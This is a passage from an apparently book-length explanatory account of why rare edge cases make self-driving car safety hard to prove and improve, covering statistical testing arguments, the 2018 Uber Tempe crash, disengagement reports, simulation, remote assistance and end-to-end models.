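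The saving therefore comes entirely from the starting belief, and someone who was already 95 percent sure would need no test driving. Zhao and colleagues accept that it is unclear how anyone could justify such confidence in a car that relies on machine learning. Their method also becomes much stricter than RAND's once deaths occur. After 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles to support the claim that the car is 20 percent safer than a human, compared with 5 billion under RAND's method. When they wrote, Waymo had driven just over 20 million miles on public roads, less than a third of the lowest of these figures.

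### Software updates

Both calculations assume that the car stays the same throughout the test. Koopman (2025) objected in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, another message to the same list, that each software update, perhaps one a week, may invalidate the earlier miles. RAND's hundred cars would go through about 650 weekly updates before finishing their 275 million miles, and the roads and traffic would change too.

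How many more miles a car must drive after a software update depends on how sure the assessor is that the update did not make it less safe. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that receives new software just after completing its 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, all of the old miles count and the car needs no more. If the assessor is 99 percent sure, the new version needs another 19 million clean miles. At 80 percent, it needs 170 million, more than twice what the original car needed. It can need more than the original because the assessor's 90 percent belief in hundredfold safety applied only to the old version. For the new one, the assessor believes only that it is probably no worse. The same figures apply when a company moves an unchanged car to a new city.

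Zhao and colleagues argue that a company can't conclude its newest version is the safest just because its disengagement rate, which measures how often safety drivers have to take over, has fallen every year. The rate can fall for years even though some of the updates made the car worse, and a forecast based on the trend won't reveal a bad update until the next failure. Disengagements can also become rarer because safety drivers pay less attention as the car improves.

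More recent work from the same university shows that the quality of the records matters too. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studied a safety monitor that can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. If the log records only that the monitor failed, and not which kind of failure it was, an assessor who tries to be cautious can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

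A company can also launch without proof that its cars are safe, and limit the damage if they aren't by starting with only a few. It then uses their safe miles to justify a slightly larger fleet. Bishop and colleagues call this "confidence bootstrapping" and have worked out how fast the fleet may grow. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), they consider this approach inevitable because safety claims made before a launch have a real chance of being false.

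### Koopman's argument against drive-fail-fix

RAND asked how to prove that a finished car is safe, but developers drive test miles mainly to improve the car by recording and fixing each failure. In 2018, Koopman argued that this drive-fail-fix approach could stop making progress long before the car was safe enough.

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) assumed a billion miles of testing. That is ten times the distance between fatal crashes for human drivers, and about 25 round trips on every road in the world. He imagined two scenarios, both with a dangerous surprise once per million miles. In the first, there are a hundred kinds of surprise and each occurs once per 100 million miles, so the car meets every kind about ten times during the test.

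The other car faces a hundred thousand kinds of surprise, each of which turns up once per 100 billion miles. In a billion miles it meets only about 1 percent of them. If the developers repair every one they find, they will have made about 995 repairs, ten times as many as the developers of the hundred-kind car, but the average distance between surprises will rise only from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

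Koopman called this limit the heavy tail ceiling. He concluded in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* that a safe car must also detect when it has met something unfamiliar, and stay safe while it can't determine how to respond. Testing in simulation has a similar weakness if developers keep running the same scenarios. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) compared this to spraying a field with one pesticide, because software that has passed a set of tests is free only of the bugs those tests can find.

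The argument is valid, but Koopman made up the number of kinds of surprise and assumed that each repair fixes only one kind. Whether a real development programme stalls depends on how many kinds there are, how common each one is, and how much each repair helps with similar cases.

### A model of drive-fail-fix

A simple model shows how much the frequencies matter. It is an illustration, and none of its numbers come from real cars. Suppose that situation i occurs p_i times per mile, that the car always fails the first time it meets the situation, and that the developers then fix it for good. The chance that the car has not yet met situation i after N miles is exp(−p_i·N). The failure rate that remains is the sum over all situations:

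failure rate after N miles = Σ p_i · exp(−p_i·N)

In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) analysed nearly the same sum for a program that memorizes examples and fails on anything new. The result depends on how quickly the situations get rarer. Under a power law, the k-th most common situation occurs at a rate proportional to k^(−a). With a = 2, the tenth most common situation occurs a hundredth as often as the most common one.

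Suppose the kth most common driving situation occurs at a rate proportional to k^(−a), with a > 1. After N miles, the car has met nearly every situation that occurs more than once per N miles, and hardly any of the rarer ones. The boundary lies at a rank k proportional to N^(1/a). The combined rate of all situations beyond rank k is proportional to k^(1−a), so the remaining failure rate falls roughly as N^(−(1−1/a)). At a = 2, the failure rate is roughly proportional to 1/√N, so cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times as many miles.

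If there are instead m equally common situations with a combined rate of L per mile, the failure rate after N miles is L·exp(−L·N/m). This decline is exponential, so each tenfold reduction takes the same number of miles.

The table compares two cars that both start with one failure per 608 miles. One fails in infinitely many situations, whose frequencies follow a power law with a = 2, and the most common occurs once per 1,000 miles. The other fails in a hundred equally common situations.

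| Test miles | Miles per failure, power law | Miles per failure, 100 equal situations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 608 | 608 |
| 100,000 | 11,300 | 3,150 |
| 1 million | 36,000 | 8.5 billion |
| 10 million | 113,000 | Practically no failures left |
| 1 billion | 1.1 million | Practically no failures left |
| 100 billion | 11 million | Practically no failures left |

After 100,000 miles, the power-law car goes nearly four times as far between failures as the other car. Its most common failures appear almost immediately, and fixing them removes most of the risk. A developer who sees such quick progress has no reason yet to suspect a heavy tail. By a million miles, the other car has almost no failures left to fix, while the power-law car still fails every 36,000 miles. It would need 10 trillion test miles, more than Americans drive in three years, to reach one failure per 113 million miles, which is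 near the human rate for fatal crashes.

Koopman's hypothetical car with 100,000 kinds of surprise doesn't have a power-law tail, because he made every kind equally common. Its failure rate would fall exponentially, but each tenfold reduction would take 230 billion miles of driving. A developer can therefore get stuck even without a power law, if there are too many kinds of surprise and each is too rare.

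### What constant work per nine requires

In the model, the work needed for each step in the "march of nines" could mean test miles or repairs, which grow at different rates.

| How common the situations are | Miles for each further nine | Repairs for each further nine |
|---|---|---|
| All equally common | The same number each time | A tenth as many each time |
| Each rarer than the last by a fixed ratio | 10 times as many | The same number each time |
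| Power law, a = 3 | 32 times as many | 3 times as many |
| Power law, a = 2 | 100 times as many | 10 times as many |
| Power law, a = 1.5 | 1,000 times as many | 100 times as many |

If each situation is rarer than the last by a fixed ratio, perhaps half as common, engineers do the same amount of repair work for each additional nine of reliability. This distribution has a milder tail than any power law. The developer still has to collect ten times as much driving for each nine, because the next failures are ten times as far apart.

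With a power law at a = 2, failures are again ten times as far apart after each nine, and the developer also has to find and fix ten times as many. In the example above, the first nine takes about 29,000 miles, the second 2.9 million, the third 290 million and the fourth 29 billion. If each car drove 50,000 miles a year, a company would need about 60 cars to add the second nine in a year, 6,000 for the third and nearly 600,000 for the fourth.

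Besides adding cars, developers can keep up by getting more out of each mile, for instance with simulations that focus on rare crashes, as in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018). A single repair can also cover many situations. The model doesn't include this, because a program that has only memorized a fallen ladder learns nothing from it about a fallen plank. Systems that learn general rules behave differently. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes artificial data built from layers of shared rules, where the error stays high until the network has seen enough examples to work out the rules, and then drops steeply.

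The model is too optimistic in other ways. Koopman warned in 2026 that retraining a car on an edge case doesn't always teach the car to handle it. New situations also keep appearing as cities change their roads and people buy new kinds of scooter, so a real car's failure rate would level off above zero even after unlimited testing.

### Estimating what the car has not yet met

A developer can't list the situations a car has never met, but can estimate how often the car will meet a new one. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the method during the Second World War while working on German Enigma ciphers, and Good published it in 1953. The method, as described in *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011), estimates the chance that the next event will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of events.

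Suppose a fleet has recorded 1,000 difficult situations, and 150 of them were the only one of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate is 150 / 1,000, so about 15 percent of the fleet's next difficult situations will be of a new kind. If the fleet meets a difficult situation every 3,000 miles, it will meet a new kind about every 20,000 miles.

Removing one event from the log of 1,000 shows why this works. That event would be new to someone who had seen only the other 999 if it was the only one of its kind, which is true of 150 of the 1,000.

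The estimate distinguishes Koopman's two cars long before the test is over. After 100 million miles, each car has met about 100 surprises. About 37 of the hundred-kind car's surprises will be the only one of their kind so far, so its estimate is 37 percent. Nearly all of the hundred-thousand-kind car's surprises will be of different kinds, so its estimate is over 99 percent. After a billion miles and 1,000 surprises, the estimate has dropped to almost zero for the first car but is still 99 percent for the second. A developer who saw it stay that high would know that more driving of the same kind was close to useless.

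The estimate is also fairly accurate for a method that needs so little information. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case average squared error at about 0.61 divided by the number of events. For 1,000 events, the typical error is at most 2.5 percentage points. This bound assumes that the events are independent and that conditions stay the same, so an estimate from Phoenix is of little use in Boston.

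The hard part is deciding what counts as a kind. If a mattress and a sofa on the road are separate kinds, nearly every event is the only one of its kind, and the estimate is close to 100 percent. If both are "large object", the estimate is much lower, but the car may still brake for the mattress and hit the sofa. Developers also have to count the situations the car meets, not only its failures. Otherwise, if they fixed a problem after its first failure, that kind would appear only once in the log, however often the car met it again.

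A car may not be able to handle a situation it has encountered only once. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the method to situations that a system has encountered fewer than a chosen number of times, so developers can estimate how often it will be operating with too little experience.

### The curse of rarity

Koopman's argument concerns failures that developers haven't found. Liu and Feng argued that rare events are hard for a neural network to learn from even when they are in the data. They attributed this "curse of rarity" to both the rarity of dangerous events and the large number of variables in driving.

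At each step of a network's training, the software takes a batch of examples, calculates for each one the small change to the network that would improve its performance, and applies the average. Liu and Feng assume that only dangerous events provide information about safety. The changes calculated from ordinary examples then cancel out on average, but they don't cancel exactly in any one batch, which adds noise to the change that is applied.

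Liu and Feng proved a lower bound on this noise. If dangerous events make up a fraction 10^(−r) of the data, the variance of the average change is at least 10^r times what it would be if the software ignored the ordinary examples. When one example in a million is dangerous, the variance is at least a million times as large. Averaging over more examples reduces the variance in proportion, so the developer would need at least a million times as many examples to get an equally reliable result. As the car gets safer, dangerous events become rarer, and the developer needs even more examples.

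The proof simplifies by assuming that ordinary driving teaches the network nothing about safety and that the size of the changes doesn't depend on whether an event is dangerous. Liu and Feng say the second assumption is closest to true at the start of training. The first can't be strictly true, since a network that has learned to follow a cyclist on an ordinary day has learned something about avoiding one who swerves. The factor of a million is best read as the penalty for training on raw driving data without sorting it first.

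Developers can avoid much of that penalty by picking out the rare events and training on those. Liu and Feng noted in 2022 that crashes alone aren't enough, because the network also has to train on near misses in which the car did the right thing. They suggested two other approaches. One is to build systems that generalize better, more like people, who typically learn to drive in under a hundred hours. The other is to reduce the number of dangerous situations the car encounters, through defensive driving or roadside sensors.

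In the 2024 version of their article, Liu and Feng went further, writing that whether the distribution has a long tail is "not essential". They are right about two of the problems in this section. RAND's figure of 275 million miles depends only on the overall fatality rate, whether the deaths come from one kind of crash or a million. The noise in training likewise depends only on the total share of dangerous events. But the distribution matters for drive-fail-fix. If all the remaining risk came from one kind of event, developers could reproduce it on a test track and practise until the car got it right, however rare it was on the road, but they can't do that with a hundred thousand kinds they have never seen.

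### Evidence that driving risk follows a power law

The most direct evidence comes from how vehicles speed up and slow down. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) used recordings of human-driven and automated vehicles from the United States, Europe and China. They trained a network to predict each vehicle's acceleration a fifth of a second ahead, with a margin of error, and then measured how often the real acceleration was far from the prediction.

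Departures of more than five standard deviations were on average about 70,000 times as frequent as in a normal distribution, the bell curve that traffic simulations often use. A power law, shifted so that it also works for small departures, came within about 12 percent of the real frequency on average.

When Chen and colleagues simulated human traffic with the bell curve, they got no crashes in 35 million miles. With the power law, they got 3.1 crashes per million miles, compared with a real rate of about 2. For automated cars, the simulation gave 1.3 crashes per million miles, compared with a real rate of 0.6 to 1.0. This is a fairly strong test because they had not adjusted the model to match the crash statistics.

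The evidence here is stronger for heavy tails than for a power law in particular. In two of the datasets, the fitted curve is so steep that it is almost an exponential decline, which most statisticians would not call a heavy tail. The Laplace distribution, whose tails are exponential, was off by about a factor of ten on average, far less than the bell curve was.

Chen and colleagues measured how far vehicles depart from a model's predictions over a fraction of a second. Koopman's argument and the model of drive-fail-fix depend instead on how many different situations there are and how often each one occurs. The acceleration data would look the same whether a car braked unexpectedly hard for one reason or for ten thousand.

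The case that the situations themselves have heavy-tailed frequencies still rests mostly on analogy. Word frequencies in text follow a power law, as Hutter notes, and the frequencies of events on the road plausibly do too. Koopman gave no measurements in 2018, and in his 2026 essay he still describes the heavy tail as something to expect. A developer with a large fleet could test this by sorting the difficult situations its cars have met into kinds and counting how many kinds they have met once, twice and ten times.

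## Since 2018: How developers have dealt with rare situations

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself on a dry road under street lights, with a safety driver at the wheel. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

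The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, examined the car's records. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
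| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and nowhere by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its category and past positions, but it discarded the past positions whenever the category changed. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history of movement. The software also assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

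The car was 243 feet away, 3.9 seconds before the impact, when the software calculated that she was travelling along the next lane. The car could have stopped in about 140 feet at the hardest braking Uber allowed the software. The software did not place her in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact, when it was too late to stop. It then held off braking for one second, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily and had built in a delay. After the delay, it sounded an alert and planned only a gentle slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard for a crash it could make less severe but not prevent. The safety driver, who had been looking down at her phone, began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact.

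The Uber crash was an edge case that combined three common things: a pedestrian, a bicycle and a mid-block crossing. The NTSB still named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing one. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its category changes. This should help with anything the software has trouble classifying, such as a person carrying a ladder. The simple drive-fail-fix model left out repairs that each cover many situations.

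### California's disengagement reports

Outsiders had few ways to judge the progress of such test programmes. The best known relied on data from California, which required every company testing there to report its disengagements once a year. Reporters used the data to rank the companies by miles driven per disengagement.

Waymo's figures below come from The Robot Report for 2016, 2017 and 2023, Waymo (2019) for 2018, and Claims Journal (2020) for 2019. The 2020 figure comes from *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021), the 2021 figure from the consultancy IDTechEx, and the 2025 figure from the campaign group Consumer Watchdog. The last column extends the average growth of 55 percent a year between 2016 and 2020.

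| Year | Waymo's miles per disengagement | If the growth had continued |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5,128 | – |
| 2017 | 5,596 | – |
| 2018 | 11,017 | – |
| 2019 | 13,219 | – |
| 2020 | 29,945 | – |
| 2021 | About 8,000 | 47,000 |
| 2023 | 17,311 | 112,000 |
| 2025 | 19,234 | 272,000 |

In 2021 the figure fell by almost three quarters, and four years later it was still well below its peak. Waymo attributed the fall to its switch to a new vehicle, a Jaguar. It had also shifted much of its testing from Silicon Valley to San Francisco, and IDTechEx blamed the city's dense traffic, cyclists and pedestrians. Brad Templeton pointed out in 4brad's *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* (2022) that nobody outside the company could separate the effects of the two changes, because they happened at the same time.

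The trend was misleading because the disengagement rate depends on both the car and its surroundings. A company looking for its car's weaknesses moves to harder streets as the car improves, which can make the rate worse. Waymo had warned of this two years before the decline, writing that disengagements would occur as it entered new territory and that they were useful because each one exposed a problem to solve.

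The figure was a poor guide to readiness. Waymo opened its driverless service in Chandler just before its California figure fell sharply, and kept expanding. In 2021 its test cars had 23 collisions, all minor, in 2.7 million miles in San Francisco. That is one per 117,000 miles, close to Templeton's rough estimate of one minor ding per 100,000 miles for human drivers. The comparison makes the software look better than it was, because safety drivers were in the cars to prevent collisions.

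Disengagement figures were even harder to compare between companies. Templeton explained that each company decides which of its software's constant internal warnings are serious enough to hand back control. The more sophisticated teams replay disengagements in a simulator to find out whether anything would have happened without them. In 2023 the robotaxi company Zoox reported 177,602 miles per disengagement, ten times Waymo's figure, though Waymo had a much larger and more varied service area. By 2025 Zoox's figure had dropped to 60,682, based on only 20 disengagements. In January 2020 Cruise's founder, Kyle Vogt, had called it "a myth" that such numbers showed whether a car was ready for commercial use.

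Even so, researchers kept using disengagement figures because they had nothing else. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues compared 20 disengagements per million miles for self-driving cars with 1.9 crashes per million miles for human drivers, and concluded that the cars were still much less safe. The comparison cannot support that conclusion, because a disengagement is not a crash.

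California dropped the requirement in 2026. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. Companies must now report takeovers that follow a malfunction or degradation serious enough to stop the system from driving reliably. They must also report hard braking and cars that get stuck, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

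### Collecting rare cases from fleets

The most direct response to rare situations is to drive until the cars have encountered them. Drago Anguelov, who led Waymo's research team, said in a 2019 lecture at MIT, *Drago Anguelov (Waymo)*, that Waymo was still finding new scenarios after 10 million miles on public roads. He showed a cyclist carrying a stop sign, poles spilling onto the road in front of the car, and pedestrians in dinosaur costumes. In another clip, a driver ran a red light at high speed just as the Waymo car was about to set off on green.

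A fleet could still meet new scenarios after 10 million miles even if the tail is not heavy. In the milder of Koopman's two imaginary worlds, which has only a hundred kinds of dangerous surprise, a fleet would have met about ten surprises by then, nearly all of different kinds. Anguelov didn't say how many kinds had been seen only once, which would help to tell the two worlds apart.

He said the value of extra driving falls as the miles accumulate, since most of them show common scenes that the car already handles. Waymo therefore focused on selecting which recordings to use. The cars label what they see as they drive, and software uses those labels to decide which recordings to keep. Engineers who have one example of a strange event can search the archive for others like it. They also look for moments when the car's models were uncertain, or when their output changed from one instant to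 the next, as the classification did in Tempe. People then label the chosen scenes, engineers retrain and test the models, and cars running the new version collect more recordings.

Software can do some of the labelling without people. A recording of a cyclist approaching a parked car also shows what the cyclist did next, so the software can use the later seconds to label the earlier ones. It then trains a model to predict the outcome from the earlier seconds alone.

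Selection of this kind avoids much of the "curse of rarity" that Liu and Feng described. But it can't add an event that no car has recorded, and it may miss one that the models misread with confidence, because a confident mistake doesn't look unusual to the search software.

Tesla has a much larger source of recordings in its customers' cars. A reader of Templeton's analysis, defending the company in 2022, estimated that it was gathering tens of millions of miles of data a month, more than Waymo had driven in its first ten years. In the power-law example of the previous section, the third nine of reliability required 290 million test miles, which a fleet driving 30 million miles a month would cover in ten months. The fourth nine required 29 billion, which would take the same fleet 80 years.

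But the same reader conceded that in most videos Tesla's system needed a human to step in every few miles at best. A developer whose car fails that often has more failures than it can study, so the rarity of edge cases can't have been Tesla's main problem in 2022. The records were also harder to interpret than those of a professional test fleet. Templeton, who used the system in his own Tesla, noted that nobody could tell which of the customers' interventions were necessary and which were just caution.

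### Simulating rare cases

A simulator can present a car with a dangerous situation as often as the developer likes. By the end of 2018, Waymo had driven more than 7 billion simulated miles, about 700 for every mile it had driven on the road. But if the simulated traffic behaves just like real traffic, dangerous situations are as rare in the simulator as on the road, and nearly all of those miles are uneventful.

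Importance sampling avoids this. The simulator makes dangerous behaviour more common than it really is, and the analyst then corrects the crash count. Suppose that drivers cut in sharply once in 10,000 trips, and that the simulator makes them do it once in ten. Each crash that follows a sharp cut-in then counts as only a thousandth of a crash. In general, if trip x has probability P(x) in real traffic and Q(x) in the altered simulator, the real crash rate is

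crash rate = average over simulated trips of [crash(x) · P(x) / Q(x)]

where crash(x) is 1 if the car crashed and 0 otherwise. The answer is right on average for any Q that gives every possible crash some chance of occurring. A good choice of Q is one that gets there with few trips.

O'Kelly and colleagues built such a simulator in 2018 for a two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California. They trained a model to imitate human drivers using recordings of traffic on that road, and placed five of these simulated drivers around the test car. For each run they recorded the shortest time to collision. The software then took the most dangerous runs (the worst 1 percent worked well), shifted the starting positions, speeds and driving styles towards those in the selected runs, and simulated the traffic again. After repeated rounds, it had learned to box in the test car and to speed up the vehicles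 behind it by 20 percent.

This produced between 2 and 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary simulation. Each processor could also run the simulation faster than real time, so O'Kelly and colleagues estimated the total speedup over road testing at 10 to 300 times the number of processors, or 1,000 to 30,000 times with a hundred processors. The simulator produced both traffic and camera images, so it tested the car's perception as well as its driving.

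Five years later, Feng and colleagues went further and trained the surrounding traffic to cause crashes. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Applying it directly failed because of the curse of rarity, so they cut the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. In one experiment, this removed 99.3 percent of the time steps, and the program learned to cause crashes where the ordinary method had made no progress.

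In the finished system, the surrounding vehicles drive normally nearly all the time. Occasionally one makes a hostile move, at a moment and with a probability that the program has learned, and the analyst corrects for these moves as described above. On a two-lane highway, this made crashes about 20,000 times as common as in normal traffic. The table gives the number of test runs needed to measure the crash rate to within 30 percent.

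| Test | With normal traffic | With trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

In the last two rows, a real Lincoln drove round a test track and reacted to virtual vehicles. If a speed-up of 2,000 applied to RAND's calculation, measuring a fatality rate would take 4.4 million miles instead of 8.8 billion, a distance a modest fleet could drive.

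It would apply only to the deaths that the simulated traffic could cause. Feng and colleagues modelled other vehicles and the shape of the road, but their simulation had no weather, roadworks or woman with a bicycle. O'Kelly and colleagues say that their method is most useful when the traffic model is accurate. Both methods sharply reduce the amount of testing needed to measure the risks included in the simulator, but neither reveals which risks are missing. They therefore help much more with RAND's problem of proof than with Koopman's hundred thousand unknown kinds of rare situation.

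The two papers are also about testing. Feng and colleagues suggested that the near misses their system generates could help train a car as well, but left that for later work.

### Shrinking the operating domain

A developer can also keep the car away from situations it can't handle. If the operating domain excludes snow, the car will never face the problems snow causes, including those no engineer has imagined. Collecting and simulating rare situations can't protect against problems that no one has recorded or imagined.

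Uber's tests in Tempe had fairly typical limits. The software would switch on only along routes where Uber had already mapped every kerb, sign and traffic signal. It drove at no more than 45 miles per hour and stayed off highways, and the safety drivers were not to use it in heavy rain or snow. The car compared its sensor readings with the map to confirm its position.

Templeton compared a detailed map to being able to see over the next hill and around the next corner. The map records what people have worked out about a road, which the car would otherwise have to infer on the spot. A fleet that keeps to one area also has fewer cases in its tail. An odd junction or a local parking custom may be extremely rare in the country as a whole, but a fleet that works the same streets every day meets it constantly.

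Maps and weather limits help much less with people, who behave unpredictably in every neighbourhood. The Tempe crash happened inside Uber's operating domain, on a mapped road in good weather, during the car's second loop of an established test route. Maps also go out of date. Koopman notes that a map may help a car tell a permanent stop sign from one in a construction worker's hand, but that the map may be wrong.

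A small domain also postpones some of the work, because the company must handle the excluded situations as it expands. Waymo's disengagements showed this when it moved into San Francisco, though its new vehicle makes that evidence less clear. Templeton's reader argued that Tesla was right to attempt every road at once, because a slightly less safe system that works everywhere would save more lives than a safer one in a few districts. Templeton replied that driving at that level everywhere was a goal "for a long way down the road" and made no sense for a first product. The first driverless taxi services all started in small domains.

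Regulators now restrict the operating domain for safety too. Under California's 2026 rules, the state can limit a company's fleet size or the places, speeds and weather in which its cars may drive. A company must also complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to launch a service with ordinary cars. Each distance is less than 0.02% of the 275 million miles in RAND's easiest test, so these tests can only screen out cars that are plainly not ready. The state therefore also asks for a structured argument that the car is safe.

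### Remote assistance

Situations that nobody has foreseen will still arise inside the operating domain. When they do, the car stops or slows down and asks a person in an office for help. Koopman calls this remote assistance the "unlikely hero" of driverless cars and regards it as the industry's unspoken admission that it cannot train its cars for everything. He doubts that robotaxis are viable without remote assistance, except within very narrow limits.

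Remote assistance turns what could have been a crash into a delay, but it doesn't reduce the number of rare situations that cars can face. In a July 2026 essay, Koopman names four conditions for remote assistance to work.

A car that relies on remote help must be able to detect when it needs help. Koopman considers this problem far from solved, because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in the situations they have not trained on. Uber's software would have been poorly suited to remote help, because it had a definite prediction of the woman's path at almost every moment, and the prediction was wrong.

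The helper must also understand the scene, which may take more than a live picture. The current view may not show whether a person lying in the road tripped or was hit by the car, whether the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back, or whether something is under its wheels.

The helper must also have enough time and control. Koopman thinks it can take tens of seconds or longer to understand a complicated scene, while traffic keeps moving. Some companies may also forbid staff to move a car remotely, for good safety reasons, so a helper who knows exactly what to do may be unable to do it.

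Finally, the helper has to be right. If the car requests help with a traffic light and the helper mistakes red for green, the car cannot detect the error before it enters the junction. Koopman rejects the industry's description of such staff as a friend the car can phone for advice, because the car's safety depends on their answers.

A rough calculation, with invented error rates, shows how the conditions combine. Let p be the rate of difficult situations per mile, q the share in which the car fails to ask, and h the share of requests in which the help fails. Then

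unresolved situations per mile = p · [q + (1 − q) · h]

If one mile in 3,000 is difficult, as Waymo's search of its own logs suggested, and q and h are both 1 percent, the car is left without a good answer about once in 150,000 miles. Perfect helpers would reduce that only to once in 300,000 miles, because they never hear about the cases in which the car doesn't ask for help. Further progress depends on the car's ability to recognize when it needs help.

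The cost depends on how many cars one person can look after. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any one time for its roughly 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*. If all the cars were on the road, each could get at most 84 seconds of an assistant's attention per hour, on average. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, a rule they have since loosened.

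Human Progress takes Waymo's ratio as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of driving by themselves. The ratio does rule out the idea that people in an office are steering the cars, but it doesn't show that the cars ask for help whenever they should, because a car that wrongly continues without asking adds nothing to the staff's workload.

A staffing ratio that is adequate on a normal day can also fail when many cars need help. If a power cut knocked out the traffic lights and 300 of the 3,000 cars asked for help at once, 230 of them would have to wait. Koopman urges companies to plan staffing for such surges, and for hurricanes and earthquakes they have not yet experienced. California's new rules set licensing and training standards for remote staff.

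Koopman writes that every driverless-car incident in the news is a failure of one of his four conditions. The conditions cover nearly everything that could go wrong once a car meets something it can't handle, so his claim is less informative than it sounds. The conditions are more useful for sorting failures, because a car that never requests help needs a different fix from a helper who gives the wrong answer.

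### End-to-end models, reasoning and generated worlds

In his 2019 lecture, Anguelov divided the work of a self-driving car into three tasks. Perception identifies the objects around the car, prediction estimates where they will go, and planning chooses what the car should do. An end-to-end model replaces some or all of these stages with a single neural network that learns to drive from sensor data. One of the two systems that O'Kelly and colleagues tested in 2018 was an end-to-end model. By 2025 the approach had become prominent enough for Waymo to publish its collection of rare scenes, the one-in-3,000-miles set described earlier, specifically for end-to-end driving.

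End-to-end learning is attractive for rare situations because nobody has to anticipate the categories. Uber's software went wrong because it had to classify the woman as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and it made different assumptions about movement for each label. A network that learns directly from driving could respond to something slow and solid crossing the road without first classifying it. Koopman accepts that end-to-end learning seems to produce sophisticated behaviour with less engineering at the start.

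He objects that when an end-to-end system has learned a bad behaviour, it can be hard to work out which new training data would change it. He suspects this is why retraining sometimes fails to fix a known fault, and he cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses. He presents the link to end-to-end learning as speculation and says the question is still open.

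The Tempe investigators had a record, updated several times a second, of how the software classified the woman and where it predicted she would go. They traced the error to a rule about discarding past positions, and Uber changed the rule. A pure end-to-end network has no such rule to find. Its developers can add examples of people pushing bicycles and test again, but they may not know whether they have fixed the general fault or only the case of bicycles. If that is common, end-to-end learning makes the first nines of reliability easier to reach and the later ones harder.

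Models that reason in language offer a possible way around this. Before each move, they write out a description of the scene and a reason for what they will do. Such a model may have been trained on text about construction workers and hand-held stop signs even if no car in the fleet has recorded one, so it could in principle handle the combination the first time. The written reasons would also give engineers something to inspect after a mistake. Both benefits depend on the car doing what its reasoning recommends, and it often doesn't, according to the title of a 2026 paper mentioned earlier, *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*.

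If one of these models fails on half as many rare scenes as its predecessor, that is a large improvement by the standards of machine learning, but it adds only 0.3 of a nine. Cutting the failure rate tenfold, which adds a full nine, would take more than three such halvings. The gains would also apply to the tail only if the test scenes represented situations that no fleet has yet recorded.

The other recent development is using generative AI, which can make artificial images and video, to produce training scenes. A developer could ask for a person pushing a bicycle across an unlit road in heavy rain and get a thousand versions. Koopman expects this to help with some edge cases made of familiar parts, but he thinks it probably won't be enough, because the generator is also a statistical product of its data.

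The number of combinations is another difficulty. A thousand familiar objects and actions can form about 166 million different sets of three, most of which don't affect how a car should drive. A person or program has to find the ones that do. The search method of O'Kelly and colleagues suggests how, because it can find dangerous scenarios even when its traffic model gives the wrong frequency for them. Generated scenes may therefore be useful for finding failures well before they are reliable for estimating how often a car will fail on the road.

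## 2020 to 2023: Competing explanations for the delay

In December 2020, two months after Waymo opened its driverless taxi service near Phoenix, Uber gave up building a self-driving car. It transferred its self-driving unit of about 1,200 people to Aurora, a start-up whose chief executive, Chris Urmson, had led Google's self-driving project. Uber also invested $400 million in Aurora and received a 26 percent stake (Chapman and Hull, 2020, *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora*). The unit was spending about $500 million a year and would have run out of money by the end of 2021, the year Uber was aiming to make a profit.

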